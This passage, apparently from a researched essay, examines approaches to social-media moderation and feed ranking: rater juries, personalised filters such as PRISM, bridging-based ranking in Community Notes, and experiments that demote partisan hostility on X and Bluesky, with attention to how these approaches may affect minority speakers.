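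Gordon and colleagues asked 18 volunteer moderators, most of them from the chat platform Discord, to design juries, and analysed 16 of them. The proportion of non-White members in these juries was 2.9 times that in the original pool of raters, and the proportion of non-binary members was 31.5 times as high. The juries changed the verdict on 14% of comments. Without an independent measure of harm, nobody can say whether the new verdicts were better.

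The system predicted individual raters' scores more accurately than a conventional model did. On the scale from 0 to 4, the conventional model's predictions were off by 0.90 on average, and by 1.12 for Black raters. Adding information about raters' groups reduced the overall error to 0.81. Modelling individuals as well reduced it to 0.61, and to 0.65 for Black raters. The figures for Black raters measure how well the system predicts their opinions of comments, so they don't tell us how it treats comments that Black people write.

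A jury could help minority speakers if its members understood their speech. Drag queens, for instance, might approve the mock insults that Perspective scored as toxic. But LGBTQ+ raters were more likely than others to call comments toxic, so giving them more seats could get more comments removed, including some by other LGBTQ+ people.

Jury learning lets a platform choose whose judgments count, instead of defaulting to the majority of whoever happened to label the data, but jurors still rate how toxic a comment seems to them. If they rate political arguments as toxic because they find them unpleasant, the model will learn to do the same. The system also allows a different jury for each topic, such as more women for comments about women's issues. That seems sensible, but the choice is harder for immigration, where the platform must decide whether to give extra seats to immigrants, to people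 who live near the border, or to neither.

### A filter for each reader

A platform could also let people filter their own feeds. Many sites already let users mute words, but this can take work. *Ignorance is Not Bliss* (2025), a study of personalised moderation for hate against disabled people, describes users entering words and their variations themselves.

Language models can reduce that work. *Promptimizer* (Wang, Yurechko and Zhang, 2025) lets people describe unwanted comments in ordinary language, label a few examples and correct the filter's typical mistakes. Ten YouTube creators, with audiences from under 500 subscribers to over a million, used a tool based on this method for three weeks, and all of them created several kinds of filter. Because the instructions are readable, a creator can check whether a filter targets threats or mere criticism.

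Other systems infer a person's filter from what they flag. *Who Decides What Is Harmful?* (Gajewska, Wawer and colleagues, 2026) presents one called PRISM, which gives each user a separate tolerance threshold for ten qualities, including insult, dehumanization and violence. PRISM was up to 32% more accurate than systems that treated everyone alike.

A flag can still change the wrong threshold in PRISM. When someone flags a post, PRISM lowers their threshold for every quality on which the post scored below that threshold. Suppose a new user has an insult threshold of 0.5 and flags a politely worded threat that scores 0.05 for insults. The insult threshold would fall to about 0.37, so PRISM would treat the user as more sensitive to insults after they flagged a post that contained almost no insult. The threshold can rise again if the user later leaves insulting posts unflagged.

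A personal filter limits such mistakes to one reader, but it limits the protection to that reader too. If someone posts a woman's home address and urges strangers to visit her, hiding the post from her feed doesn't make her safer, because the strangers can still read it. Gajewska and colleagues accept that a platform needs common safety standards as well as personal thresholds. *What If Moderation Didn't Mean Suppression?* (2025), which proposes altering posts for individual readers, leaves open which harms the platform should handle for everyone.

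Many people wouldn't think a personal filter is enough. In the study by Kumar's team, about 70% of the time that people didn't want to see a comment, they also thought the site shouldn't allow it.

For political topics, personal filters seem fairer than demoting posts for everyone, because an author loses only readers who don't want politics. But minority speakers could still lose much of their audience. If most people in a neighbourhood filter out upsetting posts about race, few will see a mother's account of a stranger telling her son to go back to Africa. This would result from each neighbour's private choice, without anyone at the platform deciding to suppress her post.

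### Approval from both sides

Bridging-based ranking rewards approval from people who usually disagree. Its best-known use is Community Notes, formerly Birdwatch, in which volunteers on X write notes that add context to posts and rate one another's notes. In March 2022, bridging-based ranking replaced a majority rule there for deciding which notes were helpful, according to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026).

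The method, matrix factorization, starts with a large grid that has a row for each rater and a column for each note. Most cells are empty because nobody rates every note. The software looks for a few numbers per rater and per note that best reproduce the ratings it has. *Birdwatch* (2022) sets out the approach, which in simplified form is

predicted rating = average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

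The software learns whatever difference in viewpoint best accounts for how people vote, as *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) explains. Nobody tells it which raters are liberal or conservative. If only one side likes a note, the software attributes the ratings to slant, but if both sides like it, the note gets a high helpfulness value. X uses that value to decide whether to show the note.

In this invented example, 900 raters have a viewpoint of +1 and 100 have a viewpoint of −1. The average is 0.5, and all raters are equally lenient.

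| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Found helpful by the 900 | 90% | 80% |
| Found helpful by the 100 | 10% | 70% |
| Found helpful overall | 82% | 79% |
| Slant | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Helpfulness | 0 | 0.25 |

A majority vote would favour Note A because the larger side likes it so much, but bridging favours Note B. Without any helpfulness value, the formula gives Note A 90% (0.5 + 0.4) for one side and 10% (0.5 − 0.4) for the other.

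This makes it harder for one camp to take over the system by outnumbering the other. But approval from both sides isn't the same as truth or harmlessness. Suppose a post accurately reports that police in one county stop Black drivers more often than White drivers, and one political side rejects it. Its ratings could look like Note A's. In Community Notes, the result would be a missing note. If a feed ranked ordinary posts this way, people with a justified complaint could lose their audience because their opponents disliked hearing it.

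Bridging can also overlook a minority's objections. According to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), X represents each person's viewpoint with a single number to avoid fitting the model to random patterns. That number may capture the main political divide but miss others. Suppose 5% of raters are disabled, and only 10% of them find a note helpful, compared with 80% of the other raters on both political sides. If disabled raters are spread evenly across the two sides, their objections lower the note's helpfulness score only from 0.30 to about 0.27.

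### Bridging in a feed

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this idea on posts. The experiment ran for six months around the 2024 presidential election and used a browser extension to show 9,386 Americans either their usual feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit or one of five alternatives.

One alternative, called Diverse Approval, replaced posts about politics and social issues with other posts on these subjects. A language model chose posts that it predicted both the average Democrat and the average Republican would find valuable, interesting and engaging. Because the method considered only these two average people, the views of a Black Republican or a disabled Democrat might hardly affect the choice.

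The researchers measured affective polarization, which is hostility towards supporters of the opposing party. One measure was a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate their warmth towards each party from 0 to 100. Across all five alternatives, the gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other party narrowed by about 1.5 degrees. The estimated effect of Diverse Approval alone was also a reduction in polarization, but it wasn't statistically significant.

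Another feed promoted posts with qualities such as compassion and reasoning, as scored by Perspective's newer classifiers. It had no significant effect on polarization. A version that also demoted insults, attacks on identity and moral outrage reduced polarization by 0.042 standard deviations. But the difference between the two versions wasn't statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't establish that demoting hostility caused the reduction.

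Participants who saw the changed feeds reported slightly worse experiences on average, and their support for partisan violence didn't change significantly. Stray and colleagues acknowledge that researchers disagree about whether hostility between parties leads to violence or undemocratic behaviour. A small drop in polarization may be worthwhile, but it is only indirect evidence of less harm.

### Demoting partisan hostility

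A more direct approach is to define the damaging content and test what happens when people see less of it. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) used this approach with 1,256 X users during the 2024 election campaign. *Science* published the study in November 2025.

The preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), describes the procedure in detail. Software first picked out political posts. A language model then checked each one for eight features:

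- hostility towards the other party
- support for undemocratic practices
- support for partisan violence
- support for undemocratic candidates
- opposition to cooperation between parties
- distrust of other people
- a wish to keep a social distance from opponents
- biased evaluation of politicized facts

A post with at least four of these features counted as expressing antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity. The experiment lasted ten days, and all feeds stayed unchanged for the first three. For the next seven, the software moved such posts down in some participants' feeds and added more of them to others'. Control groups kept their normal feeds.

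In surveys just after the experiment, people who had seen fewer of these posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group did, and people who had seen more felt 2.48 degrees colder than theirs. The confidence interval for the first result ran from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be very small. The researchers compare the effect to about three years of the long-term rise in American partisan hostility, but they don't know how long it lasted.

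This is better evidence than a drop in toxicity scores would be, because the researchers measured the outcome separately from the labels they used to rank posts. It shows that the chosen content affected something people care about, but not that less partisan hostility would prevent violence.

The method was also much narrower than demoting politics as a whole. Before the changes, about 32% of the posts participants saw were political, and a third of those met the definition. One of the researchers, Chenyan Jia, told Northeastern University that possible concerns about censorship had led the team not to remove any posts. Yet people in the reduced-exposure group saw 91.2% fewer of the targeted posts than their control group.

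The downranked posts could include some justified complaints. For example, someone might write, "That party closed our neighbourhood's polling station again. Don't trust its voters, don't befriend them, and don't let our side make deals with them." This post could meet four criteria: hostility towards the party, distrust, social distance and opposition to cooperation. The system would rank it lower even if the claim about the polling station were true. A calmer version would probably keep its place, but people who have just lost their polling station may not feel calm enough to write one.

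### What people say they want

A ranking system can also ask users what they want instead of inferring it from what they click. Milli and colleagues compared the two approaches on Twitter in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025). The political tweets that the algorithm recommended often left users angry or sad, and users didn't prefer them. Ranking by users' stated preferences reduced angry and partisan content but risked reinforcing echo chambers, in which people mostly meet views they already hold.

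Stated preferences are useful evidence about satisfaction, but they don't measure harm to anyone else. Someone may sincerely enjoy posts that humiliate a minority, or find a minority's complaints tedious. A feed that satisfied that person perfectly could amplify the abuse or hide the complaints.

### The Bluesky experiment

In 2026, *Nature* published an experiment led by William Brady that tested three feeds on Bluesky around the 2024 election. The researchers randomly assigned 2,000 American users to one of the feeds for eight weeks, according to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026). One feed showed the newest posts first, one ranked posts by predicted engagement, and one, called "diversified extremity", reduced the influence of extreme users.

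After the election, people with the engagement feed saw 57.3% more political posts than people with the newest-first feed, according to Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026). The diversified feed showed less political and toxic content than the engagement feed, and after the election its users said they enjoyed Bluesky more than engagement-feed users did.

According to the supplement to *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, the study's diversified formula ranks posts about politics or social issues lower if Perspective rates them as toxic and higher if it rates them as constructive. It also lowers posts on these topics by anyone who posts more than five times in 24 hours. It ranks all other posts by predicted engagement alone. This differs from Brady's statement to Kellogg Insight that the researchers weren't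 making "any kind of top-down decision about content itself".

As in Facebook's 2021 tests, a conflict signal therefore counts only against posts classified as political. The supplement's examples of toxicity include a delighted, profanity-filled announcement that someone had fixed the interface of the 3D program Blender. The formula wouldn't have penalized that post, but it could have penalized a post celebrating an election result in the same style.

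The size of the penalty matters too. In a pilot, the researchers multiplied the logarithm of a post's likes by

(0.965 × toxicity + 1.02 × constructiveness) ÷ (toxicity + constructiveness)

A purely toxic post with 1,000 likes would rank level with a purely constructive one with about 690 likes. Even this fairly mild adjustment reduced the toxic share of the top 250 posts from 4.3% to 2.8%, close to the 2.9% share on Bluesky as a whole.

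In the full experiment, the diversified feed had a higher share of group-related, moral and emotional posts than Bluesky as a whole, but a lower share than the engagement feed. The reduction therefore looks more like partly undoing an earlier boost than suppressing these posts. The average could still hide losses for particular speakers. Perspective's problems with dialect and words for identity groups could push down harmless political posts by Black or gay users, and the limit on frequent posting could affect a local reporter covering a protest live.

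These feed experiments mainly measured what readers saw, felt and did, rather than whose posts lost reach. Stray's team recorded 196 million items that participants saw. With suitable information about the people who posted them, researchers could use such records to check whether a feed that makes readers less hostile also reduces some speakers' reach.
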